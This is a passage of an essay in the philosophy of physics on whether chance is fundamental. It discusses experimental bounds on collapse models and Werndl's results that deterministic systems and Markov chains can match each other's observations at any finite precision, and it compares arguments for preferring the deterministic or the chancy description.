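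Other searches cover different values of r. *Improved bounds on collapse models from rotational noise of LISA Pathfinder* (2025) uses the tiny rotations of objects inside a spacecraft to set a stronger limit where r is large. For one gravitational model, *Gravitational Poissonian Spontaneous Localization Model of Hybrid Quantum-Classical Newtonian Gravity* (2026) shows that neutron stars would heat up if λ were too high or too low, so their temperatures limit it from both sides. For CSL, λ should be high enough that a barely visible disc of graphene, a hundredth of a millimetre in radius, collapses to one place within about a hundredth of a second, before a human eye could notice it in two. If experiments pushed the upper limit below this lower one, CSL would no longer solve the measurement problem.

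A positive result would be the most direct evidence for basic chance that any proposed experiment could provide. *Atomic correlation effects in collapse-induced spontaneous radiation* (2026) calculates the X-rays expected from xenon and germanium, and the shape of the spectrum at low energies could show which collapse theory was right. Such a signal would count heavily against Bohm's and Everett's theories. Continued failure to detect one would support them much less, because collapses could be weaker than expected, or chance could enter at measurement without producing extra radiation.

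Even after a positive result, a determinist could suggest that the noise comes from a finer mechanism with strict laws, just as the averages in Boltzmann's section 91 might come from one. Bell's theorem would restrict that mechanism, but some such mechanism can always be constructed mathematically.

### The same readings from law and from chance

Repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1, dropping any whole part, matches a fair coin if each result is read as heads or tails according to which half of the range it is in. A better instrument might show which eighth it is in. If the number is 0.3, the reading is "third eighth", which covers 0.25 to 0.375. Doubling maps that interval to 0.5 to 0.75, so the next reading will be the fifth or sixth eighth. If the starting number was equally likely to be anywhere in the range, each has a probability of 1/2, whatever the earlier readings were.

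A machine with only eight states and no hidden number can produce every series of readings with exactly the same probability as the doubled number does. From its third state, it moves to the fifth or sixth with equal chance, and its other states have similar rules. An instrument that divides the range into 1,024 parts would distinguish the eight-state machine from the doubled number, but a chance machine with 1,024 states would match those readings too, and the same construction works for any finer division.

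Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, proves that this extends beyond doubling. For many deterministic systems, and for any finite precision, a Markov chain makes the same predictions to within that precision. Mathematicians have proved that the theorem covers some systems of colliding hard spheres, and conjecture that it covers all of them. But independent coin tosses can't match such a system at *every* precision, because a fine enough reading always restricts what can come next. Readings can look chancy even without chaos. If a point moves round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn each time, then at any finite precision, the current reading doesn't always determine the next.

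Conversely, every random process has a deterministic counterpart. Its state is the complete list of past and future results, and its law is to read out the next entry. Werndl calls this a cheat. Real deterministic systems that match random processes, such as the colliding spheres, are more interesting.

A 1998 experiment ran into this problem. Pierre Gaspard and colleagues recorded the position of a Brownian particle every sixtieth of a second for about 40 minutes, and reported signs that the molecules' motion was chaotic. Critics applied the same analysis to a model without chaos and got much the same result.

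All these equivalences depend on a probability distribution over starting states, so the determinist still needs randomness at the start.

The philosopher John Winnie argued for choosing the deterministic description because it still holds however much our instruments improve, whereas each chancy description eventually has to be replaced by a larger one. His argument assumes that there is always finer detail to find. Werndl, in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, answers that if observations showed no further states beyond a certain point, the chancy description would be the better one. For observations we can make now, she appeals to indirect evidence. Measurements of planets support Galileo's law of falling bodies, although the law doesn't cover planets, because Newton's theory connects the two. A Newtonian model of some new system is likewise supported by the success of other Newtonian models,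 while a random process that merely reproduces the same observations is not.

That is a good reason to treat a tossed coin as deterministic. It is a much weaker reason to treat molecules that way, because the best-supported theory there is quantum mechanics, and the same evidence supports its deterministic and chancy versions. *Does Chance Hide Necessity?* appeals to simplicity instead. Computers produce random-looking numbers by strict rules, so perhaps every probability has a deterministic source, in which case we would need only one kind of law. Schrödinger also appealed to simplicity, but he used it to argue for chance.

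Nolland (2025), in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*, recommends believing only in what the rival descriptions share, namely the possible histories and their probabilities. On this view, determinism and indeterminism may both be features of our descriptions that correspond to nothing in reality. Nolland accepts that new evidence can rule out some descriptions, as the xenon search ruled out CSL with its original constants. But evidence can never rule out every deterministic description, because one that lists all the results in advance will fit anything. The fit of such a description is a poor reason to believe in determinism, since it would fit equally well if every molecule moved by chance.
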